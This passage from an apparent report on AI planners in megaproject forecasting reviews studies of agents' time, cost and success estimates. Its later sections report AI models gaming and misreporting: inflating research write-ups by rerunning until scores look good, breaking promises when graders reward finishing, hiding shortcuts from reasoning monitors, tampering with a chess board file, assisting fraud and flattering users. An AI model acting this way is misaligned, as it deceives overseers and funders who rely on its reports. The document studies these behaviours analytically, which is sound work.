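An AI agent fixing a faulty program can forecast how many minutes it will run, how many more tokens it will need (the units of text that AI companies usually charge for), and how likely the fix is to work. It can overestimate one of these and underestimate another, and some findings that seem to conflict are about different quantities.

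### Running time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short jobs, such as writing a function or summarising a text, and then timed them. The jobs took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for the older GPT-4o, which the paper describes as an overestimate of four to seven times. Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no significant relation to how long the jobs took.

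The models were also poor at judging which of two jobs would take longer. Garikaparthi picked 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the job labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 got only 2 of those 11 right, while the other three models got close to half. Garikaparthi infers that GPT-5 was judging time by apparent difficulty. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one of four guessing models would do so about 12 per cent of the time.

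Newer agents also tend to overestimate, though by less. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, from exam questions to software projects and automated research. Each agent forecast how long it would take on each task, and the researchers timed it in a separate run with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were too high on 63 per cent of tasks for Fable, 66 per cent for Astra and 83 per cent for Sol. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times its actual run times, and the other two agents' forecasts were about 1.3 to 1.4 times theirs.

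Garikaparthi attributes the overestimates to models having read how long tasks take people but having no access to their own speed, which depends on the hardware they run on. If so, the models are taking the outside view with the wrong reference class. They do make some allowance for being machines. In a preliminary AgentTime study, they estimated that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would themselves. The explanation also suggests that the overestimates don't come from caution. People build tunnels at human speed, so a model that relied on human durations to plan a tunnel would have no such slack in its schedule.

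When the researchers asked agents how long a finished run had taken, their answers were close as long as the transcript still contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. The experiment covered only 23 tasks, but like the earlier experiments on human memory, it supports keeping written records.

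**Working for a set time**

AgentTime also tested whether agents can work for as long as someone asks. Each agent attempted each task three times, with requested durations that ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The longest requested duration for a task was usually 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5 per cent of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
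|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4 per cent | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 per cent | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 per cent | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. The gap between Fable and Astra persisted when the researchers ran each model in the other's software, so it comes mainly from the models.

Astra doesn't always do useful work until the end of an on-time run. The researchers read transcripts of 49 such runs on practical tasks. Astra was still productive near the end in 11, rechecked earlier work in 24, and ran a command to wait after it appeared to have finished in 14. The longest time request raised the score on only about a quarter of all tasks. A funder who sets a deadline for such an agent may therefore learn little when the agent meets it. This resembles the project leaders whose work slowed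 until it matched their forecasts, although the agents had no bonus to protect.

### Resources still needed

An agent that has to ask for more money needs to know how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The models attempted a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse, where they bought and stored goods over 24 simulated weeks under limits on money, time and space.

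The researchers first recorded each run without a budget. They then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, and at every turn the model had to give a range for the budget still needed or declare the task impossible. Because the model made its estimates only during the replay, they didn't add to the resources the task used. The replays produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each pairing of model and task.

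In all 20 pairings, the models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it, at every stage of the run. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. The models' ranges were also too narrow. On software repairs, the true figure fell inside the range 7 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Skill at a task was only weakly correlated with skill at estimating it (about 0.35), so a ministry couldn't safely choose an AI estimator by how well it builds software.

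Skew may explain some of this lean, as with the log-normal costs earlier, but it doesn't explain why the models were slow to recognise failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after spending 60 per cent of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth.

**Stopping on the first alarm**

Even these late warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28 per cent (Opus) and 64 per cent (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

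The savings can be that large even though alarms come late, because the rule needs only one alarm to stop a run. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of spotting a doomed task at each of seven checks, it would have stopped about half of such runs by the seventh. The rule actually stopped 550 of the 1,094 failed runs.

The savings from stopping a run early depend on how costs build up. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents long tasks to do through a computer's command line. The third hour accounted for 51 per cent of the spending but only 21 per cent of the solutions. Each step resends a longer history to the model, so late steps cost more. A solution found in the third hour cost about 708 dollars, compared with 90 dollars in the first. Stopping every run after two hours would halve the bill and lose a fifth of the solutions, which is sensible unless a solution is worth more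 than about 700 dollars.

Unlike in a software run, a late warning in a tunnel project is worth much less than an early one because of lock-in. A half-dug tunnel also has to be made safe if it is abandoned, which isn't true of a software run.

**Learning to estimate**

Training improves these estimates, but mostly for the kind of task the model trained on. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Its ranges improved less, containing the true figure 47 per cent of the time after further training, up from 10.5. Trained models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score when tested on a different task.

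In the warehouse test, the researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The models forecast the use of storage space better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often as good at forecasting money. Because the rule takes only one line of arithmetic, an AI that forecasts project costs should have to beat it too.

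### Chance of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely another copy of the same model was to succeed at each of 100 difficult programming tasks. The models made their estimates before the work began, partway through or after it had finished. Those asked afterwards saw the finished change to the program but no test results.

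| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 per cent | 67 per cent | 47 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 per cent | 87 per cent | 67 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 per cent | 58 per cent | 17 per cent | 61 per cent |

The paper's best-known comparison, that agents succeed 22 per cent of the time but predict 77 per cent, comes from Gemini's results. The 77 per cent is its estimate after the work was finished. Its estimates before starting were worse, averaging 99 per cent.

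As the work went on, the models' confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a supervisor could learn almost nothing from the drop about which runs to stop.

An estimate that is wrong on average can still be useful if it ranks tasks correctly. The students whose theses were late, for example, were poor at predicting dates but good at predicting who would finish first. The AI estimates ranked tasks poorly. Given one task that succeeded and one that failed, estimates made before starting identified the success 53 to 64 per cent of the time, and those made after seeing the finished work did so 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference between the two sets of estimates is not statistically significant for any one model, but it suggests that seeing a plausible-looking result may raise a model's confidence more than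 it improves its ability to tell success from failure.

Telling the estimator to look for bugs before judging the work reduced its overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work. Rescaling the estimates to match past success rates worked much better. This amounts to applying an uplift, as in reference class forecasting. For the other two models, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed work, but with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

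Asking several models does not replace a record of past results, because their errors can be correlated. Before any work began, all three models gave the same verdict on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared verdicts were right.

The tasks were deliberately hard, and the models date from 2025. A newer model that solved three quarters of the tasks and predicted 77 per cent would look well calibrated even if it were no better at judging itself. The overconfidence may therefore shrink on familiar work and return on unfamiliar work, which includes most megaprojects.

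### Confidence during a failing run

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on longer, more open-ended work in *ResearchGym*. They took five award-winning research papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent to beat the best earlier method. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and 10 dollars for each attempt. It beat the earlier method in 1 of 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the paper's own method. It completed 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks on average.

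In the transcripts, the agent made optimistic statements while its work was failing. In one run, meant to train a simulated robot, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the earlier method. It had earlier predicted that scores "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. The agent made these statements after changing the code or launching a job, never after a test. Students who thought aloud in the planning experiments similarly spent most of their remarks on how the work would go.

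Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, waited for hours on a training job that had crashed. The log file stopped changing at 12:57 pm. Over the next eight hours the agent checked the file at least six times and blamed delayed output for the lack of change. Agents in these runs tended to check whether a process existed and whether the processor was busy, rather than whether results were arriving. Payment records are a weak measure of progress for the same reason.

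When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and 10 dollars, most runs levelled off and spent the extra time on retries. An agent that asked for more budget based on its own progress messages would usually have wasted it.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs. They report subtler versions in many runs. (Whether agents also misreport finished work when they gain from a good report is a matter for the next section.)

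### Which error resembles the planning fallacy

| Quantity | Direction of the error | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Mostly too high, except in two small models | The reverse of the planning fallacy |
| Resources still needed | Too low in all 20 pairings | The planning fallacy |
| Chance of success | Too high on hard programming tasks | The students who were 74 per cent certain and right 37 per cent of the time |

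An agent can underestimate its work and overestimate its time on the same task. Suppose it expects to write 20,000 tokens at 20 a second, which would take about 17 minutes, but it actually writes 40,000 at 100 a second and finishes in under 7. It estimated half the true amount of work and two and a half times the true time. If someone told it only its real speed, it would forecast just over 3 minutes and underestimate the time as well.

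This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. AgentTime and BAGEN used different models and tasks, and AgentTime asked before the work began, while BAGEN asked during it. A direct test would ask the same agent for all three quantities on the same task.

The underestimate of resources is the closest match to the planning fallacy, because it concerns how much work the agent's own task still needs. But an agent usually starts without any record of its earlier runs, so the underestimate doesn't fully meet the definition, and "optimism bias" is the safer name. The difference matters for the remedy, because students ignored their past even when reminded of it, while an agent might benefit more from a log of the resources it used in earlier runs.

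### Estimating other people's work

A ministry would mostly use an AI planner to estimate what other people will do. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) tested whether the wording of a request changes a language model's estimate of software work. The study repeated an experiment first run on human professionals. Each of 88 specifications described eight features of a real open-source program. One version of the request asked how many hours the whole job would take. The other asked how much of it a team could finish in a week, and then how long the rest would take.

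| Estimator | Median when asked about the whole job (hours) | Median when asked about one week first (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 | 150 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 135 |
| Human professionals, on a different specification | 220 | 85 |

The people's estimates dropped by more than half, and GPT-4's dropped by 96 per cent. GPT-4's estimate for the whole job also fell, from 4,000 hours to 800, when the models were told that they were the developer who would do the work instead of a project manager.

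The researchers then changed the period in the second version from one week (30 working hours) to two weeks and then four. GPT-4's median estimate rose from 150 hours to 220 and then 360. Çalıklı and Alhamed attribute this to anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to a number mentioned in the question. The estimates equal 5, about 3.7 and 3 periods, so a simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 allotted a few work periods to a job with eight features, however long each period was.

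In either case, a sponsor with an incentive to understate could get a low estimate from these models without giving them false information, by trying several wordings and submitting the answer that suits. The minister's early figure for the estuary tunnel might influence an AI planner too, although the experiment varied the length of a work period, not a customer's budget. The models are also at least two generations behind the current ones, which may give more consistent estimates. The study didn't compare any estimate with the hours the features actually took, so it can't show whether 4,000 or 150 was closer.

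**Construction costs and schedules**

*Modular Chain-of-Thought (CoT) for LLM-Based Conceptual Construction Cost Estimation* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on early-stage cost estimating. Their answers averaged 64 per cent on the study's quality score when given a plain request, and 84 per cent when the instructions split the work into steps. The score measures how complete and well reasoned an answer is, so an estimate can score well and still be far below the final cost.

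In *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, Oga asked a newer model, GPT-5.5, 40 questions that Japanese homeowners might ask about renovation prices. In the median answer, the highest price mentioned was ten times the lowest. That overstates the uncertainty, because an answer may quote both a price per square metre and a total. Repeating the questions gave better evidence of inconsistency. When Oga asked 20 of them five times each, the spread of prices changed from one run to the next on 19. Oga did not check the prices against real bills and has a commercial interest in a rival pricing tool.

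Other researchers measure agreement with experts. *Potential of Large Language Models for Construction Quotation Workflows* (Brelih, Krvina and Klinc, 2026) compared the items that models chose for a quotation with those in 596 past quotations, and GPT-5's choices matched best. The system in *CONSTRUCTA* (2025) writes schedules for building chip factories and learns from experts' feedback on them. This should make the schedules more practical, but if the experts tend to be optimistic, the system will learn to be optimistic too, because it gets their feedback long before the factory opens.

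Records of outcomes can correct for this, and a plain statistical method may use them better than a language model. *Forecasting Sales Delay through Time-aware Analysis of Sales Events in Textual Reports* (2026) predicted how late sales would close from written reports. A method built around the dates in the reports beat two Qwen3 models given a few worked examples, and ran much faster. The Qwen3 models were small, so a leading model might have done better.

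Forecasting world events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, tests the outside view more directly, since a good forecaster begins with how often such things happen. Skill at this would suggest that a model can use past frequencies when asked for a probability, but wouldn't show that it does so when asked for a plan. The wording of a question can prompt people to take either the inside or the outside view, and it greatly affected the models in the software experiment.

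### From minutes to ten years

Most of these tasks are very short. Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks took up to about 15 minutes, and ResearchGym's attempts lasted up to a day. In AgentTime, only four tasks had requests longer than about eight hours. The longest request, 60 hours, is about 1/1,500 of the length of a ten-year project.

Models, like people, can also overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. One of Garikaparthi's small models slightly overestimated trivial jobs and put very hard ones at 0.39 times their actual length. In AgentTime, a task that took Fable ten times longer got a forecast only about eight times longer. If that pattern continued, Fable's overestimates would become underestimates for tasks of more than two or three hours. The eightfold figure is uncertain enough that the change might come for tasks under an hour or practically never, so the AgentTime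 result is no reason for confidence about long projects.

False alarms also accumulate over long projects. In BAGEN, the models wrongly judged the task impossible at between 2 and 7 per cent of the moments in successful runs. A reviewer with a 3 per cent chance of making that mistake at each monthly check would wrongly condemn 97 per cent of sound tunnel projects at least once over ten years, if its mistakes were independent. A rule that stops a software run at the first alarm would therefore be reckless for such a project, though an alarm could reasonably trigger a closer look.

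The tasks also lack most of what makes megaprojects overrun. No residents object to the route, no contractors go bankrupt, and the goal never changes. The warehouse task in BAGEN is the closest to a public project, because the agent commits money and space as well as its own computing. The models were too optimistic there too, but the task covers 24 simulated weeks in 12 turns, and one agent makes every decision.

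The tests that compare models' estimates with actual outcomes cover the models' own short tasks. Tests on construction are closer to a ministry's needs, but they mostly compare models with experts or a marking scheme. Finished megaprojects would make a poor test because a model's training data probably includes the final costs of projects such as the Sydney Opera House. ResearchGym had a milder version of this problem, so it used recent papers and blocked 160 web addresses that might reveal the answers. For megaprojects, the cleanest test would be to record models' forecasts now for projects that are just starting and later compare them with the final accounts.

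## Tests of AI systems that gain from a favourable report

The models in the previous section gained nothing from a low estimate, so their errors were probably honest. A promoter who wants a grant can gain from one, and the incentive model predicts that the promoter will deliberately lower the estimate when the risk of getting caught is small. It is hard to test whether AI systems do something similar, because a false report is not evidence of a motive.

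An AI system's report resembles strategic misrepresentation if it is misleading, the system had the information to correct it, and the report would have been different if honesty had earned a higher reward. Researchers can judge whether a report is misleading by comparing it with a log of what the system did. To find out what information the system had, they usually read its written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. This reasoning serves much the same purpose as the anonymous interviews with planners, but it can leave things out. To learn whether the report depends on the reward, researchers have to change the reward and keep everything else the same.

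Nobody pays a model, so "gain" here means a better score in training or progress towards a target in its instructions.

### An overstated research report

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training AI. Epoch chose a recent method, developed by humans, that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 (the version before Fable 5.1), neither of which had seen the paper about that method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

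Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. After an adjustment for how much it slowed training, the figure was 15 per cent. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would produce some good scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them.

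Repeating a test and reporting only the best run can produce a large apparent gain. If a method does nothing and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the baseline on average. The cheapest of ten honest estimates was too low in the ministry example for the same reason, except that the ministry didn't know its winner was lucky. A funder who knew there had been ten runs could correct for this, so failing to report the number of runs matters more than repeating the test.

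The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although those methods did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Nalcor's estimate for Muskrat Falls was similarly misleading because it left out a risk the company knew about.

This is good evidence that the reports were misleading and that the models had the information to correct them. It doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The test covered only one task and didn't include a version in which the models gained more from a candid report.

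Two newer models did better, though their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried that method but dropped it after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task. Their reports were not much more candid. Astra didn't mention the human method, although it had searched the supplied code for the method's abbreviation, and Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

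### How grading can reward a flattering report

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is usually a program or another model, and it may have access to only part of the work.

Suppose a grader reads only the final report. A true report of success scores 1, an honest report of failure scores 0, and a false report of success scores 1 unless the grader spots it. If the grader spots one false report in five, false reports score 0.8 on average, so training will make them more common. For honest reports of failure to score higher on average than false reports, the grader would have to deduct more than 4 points for each false report it spots. It could instead give more than 0.8 for an honest report of failure, but then the model would gain little by succeeding.

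This process doesn't require a model to plan a deception, because training may only reinforce confident wording. But a model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. Honest and cynical promoters would likewise submit the same estimate to a funder who already knew the true cost.

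To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

Each copy was then given a coding job that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, both saved from one training run that included no safety training.

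| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the gap's growth from 16 points to 78. The pattern recurred in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In one transcript, a late copy reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, decided to make a promise and break it, and never told the supervisor. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, but it is about as close as a model can come to a planner's admission.

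This is the strongest evidence that a model's honesty can depend on the reward, because the researchers changed little else. The late version also broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it had read any documents, so its default behaviour was close to that of a model told that only finishing counts.

The 9 per cent is more encouraging, because the same model mostly kept its word when it had learned that honesty scored better. If an AI planner worked like this, its estimates would be about as honest as the approval process rewarded it for being. A funder who rewarded low figures would get them, much as the incentive model predicts for people.

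The result comes from a single training run, and the released o3 went through further training that may have changed this behaviour. The invented documents may also have altered the model in ways the researchers didn't check. Training other models to cheat had varying effects. After gpt-oss-120b, an open model, learned to cheat on programming tests, its coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 before. The same kind of training raised another model's shift from 2 points to 15.

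### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Google found out by accident what happens when a grader penalises a model for its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or passing the test without doing the task, also applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and Google used it for none of its products.

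Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

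If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by the words it used would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Organisations that punish bad news create a similar incentive, as the threat of cancellation seems to have done at HS2. People there had careers to protect and presumably knew what they were leaving out. The Google run shows only that open discussion became rarer under the penalty, which could happen without any decision to hide something.

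The lesson for a funder is much the same in both cases. If a ministry cut the budget of any project whose AI agent logged a problem, or chose its agents by how few problems they logged, the agents would log fewer problems and the projects might have more. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Britain's Red rating avoids this kind of penalty fairly well, because a project rated Red usually gets a recovery plan and interim money.

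### Impossible targets

A minister who announces a price for a tunnel before anyone has designed it may be setting a target that nobody can meet honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research set AI models a similar target by telling them to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board position. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

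These models cheated at the task rather than misreporting it, but someone who saw only the result would have read that the computer won. The experiment doesn't support the idea that newer models cheat less, and neither does a more recent evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

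METR (2026) warns that its measurement of Sol's abilities depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. OpenAI, which made the model, had to approve METR's account before publication. A Norwegian quality assurance review would not give an agency that power. The approval makes METR's unfavourable finding more credible, since OpenAI had a reason to prefer a milder one.

Some agents have gone further than cheating on tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models assisted fraud or sabotaged code. Case studies can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

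### Competing for customers and votes

Promoters also compete with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simplest training method was to train the model only on the versions the majority chose.

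Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new texts for false or harmful content, and El and Zou had people validate its judgments. The table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after the simplest form of training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9 to 1.4 per cent | 2.3 to 2.4 per cent |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 to 7.0 per cent | 5.1 to 6.4 per cent |
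| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 to 4.0 per cent | 7.8 to 6.6 per cent |

Most of these changes are small. With 1,024 test products, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 to about 15, which El and Zou report as an increase of 57 per cent but which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is too large to put down to chance. Nine of the ten rates that El and Zou measured rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate, but the general direction is still fairly convincing.

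The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

The gain in sales was real for at least one model. In 520 of 925 comparisons, people preferred Llama's product descriptions from after a second form of training, which also used the audience's comments, over its earlier ones.

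El and Zou's simplest method is the selection effect applied to text, because it keeps the winning text regardless of why it won. An engineering consultancy could do the same with cost estimates by training its AI planner on its own successful bids. Accidentally low estimates would be overrepresented in those bids, so the planner would learn to produce them even though nobody had asked for a low figure. It is unknown how strong this effect would be, because El and Zou didn't test cost estimates and their models are far smaller than the leading ones.

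### Agreeing with the user's plan

A promoter who asks an AI planner whether 1.3 billion is realistic probably hopes for a yes. Models that agree with users too readily are called sycophantic, and the training described above can make them so when users do the grading. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flattering and overly agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

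Højmark and colleagues tested what models do when the user and the grader want different things, using harmless choices such as which quotation marks to use in a program. As o3's training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the user's. Its choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and company leaders.

The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leaders. The copy trained to please users was the least reliable. On three of four sets of tasks it still leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had, so the training had only partly overcome that leaning.

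For a public project, the promoter is the user, and the funder's approval process is the closest equivalent to a grader. An AI planner might therefore write an estimate to win approval even if the promoter had sincerely asked for an accurate one. However, a test involving quotation marks is very different from budgeting a railway, and a model might give honesty more weight when the answer matters.

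### Selling the project

An AI system can also help a promoter by arguing for an estimate that is already too low. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again.

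The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. The models also beat professional fundraisers from a British canvassing firm by 5.9 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

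In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised funds for seven years. Talking with a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

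This combination is worrying for a board that has to approve a business case. HS2's directors already struggled with unwieldy papers, and an AI system could add hundreds of plausible claims with almost no effort. Limiting the length of submissions might help, judging by the experiment with human-length messages, and so might checking a random sample of claims. But the participants were online volunteers deciding on the spot, whereas officials reviewing a business case have weeks, access to experts and responsibility for the money, and can use AI systems too.

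The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had almost disappeared. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. If a project has to pass three gates over several years, the people approving it would need persuading again at each one. But the persuasion only has to last until the government signs the main contract, because lock-in then makes stopping expensive.

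## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

In the example of ten equally expensive projects, a ministry that builds the one with the lowest estimate overruns by about 45 per cent, even though every estimator is honest. An AI reviewer could reduce the overrun by estimating all ten again. Suppose its estimates are as noisy as the planner's, and the ministry averages the two estimates for each project before choosing the lowest. If the two sets of errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error falls from 20 to about 14, and the overrun falls to about 28 per cent.

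Most of that gain disappears if the reviewer tends to repeat the planner's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the standard deviation falls only to 19 and the overrun to about 41 per cent. Extra reviewers of the same kind hardly help. With that correlation, even a thousand estimates per project would leave the overrun at about 38 per cent, whereas ten independent estimates would bring it down to about 11 per cent.

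It takes less work to ask the reviewer for a new cost estimate of only the winning project and budget that amount. The ministry picked the project because the planner's estimate was low, but that doesn't bias an independent reviewer's estimate downward.

| Correlation between the planner's and reviewer's errors | Overrun if the ministry averages two estimates of all ten projects | Overrun if it budgets for the reviewer's estimate of the winner |
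|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 0.4 | 35 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.8 | 41 per cent | 33 per cent |

The method in the last column corrects the budget but not the choice, so a second estimate of all ten is still useful when true costs differ. Both methods also assume that the reviewer hasn't seen the planner's figure. An AI reviewer that starts from the planner's draft may be swayed by it, as software professionals were swayed by a customer's number.

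### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a different measure. A ministry that buys the two best models on the market, one to plan and one to review, may therefore find that both make the same mistakes.

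Panels of models suffer from the same problem. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which 100 people had already voted. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges with average correlation $\phi$ is

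$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

which gives about 2.2 votes for the nine models. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these "errors" are really minority opinions, because people disagree about such sentences too. But Kohli estimates that panels of people hold about twice as many independent votes.

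*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. A vote among these models could score at most 95 per cent, since it can't produce an answer that none of them gave. After a correction for the crudeness of right-or-wrong marks, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.78. If cost estimates behaved like maths answers, the bottom row of the table would be the realistic one. That is a big assumption, but nothing in these studies suggests that the top row is realistic.

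**A reviewer from another company**

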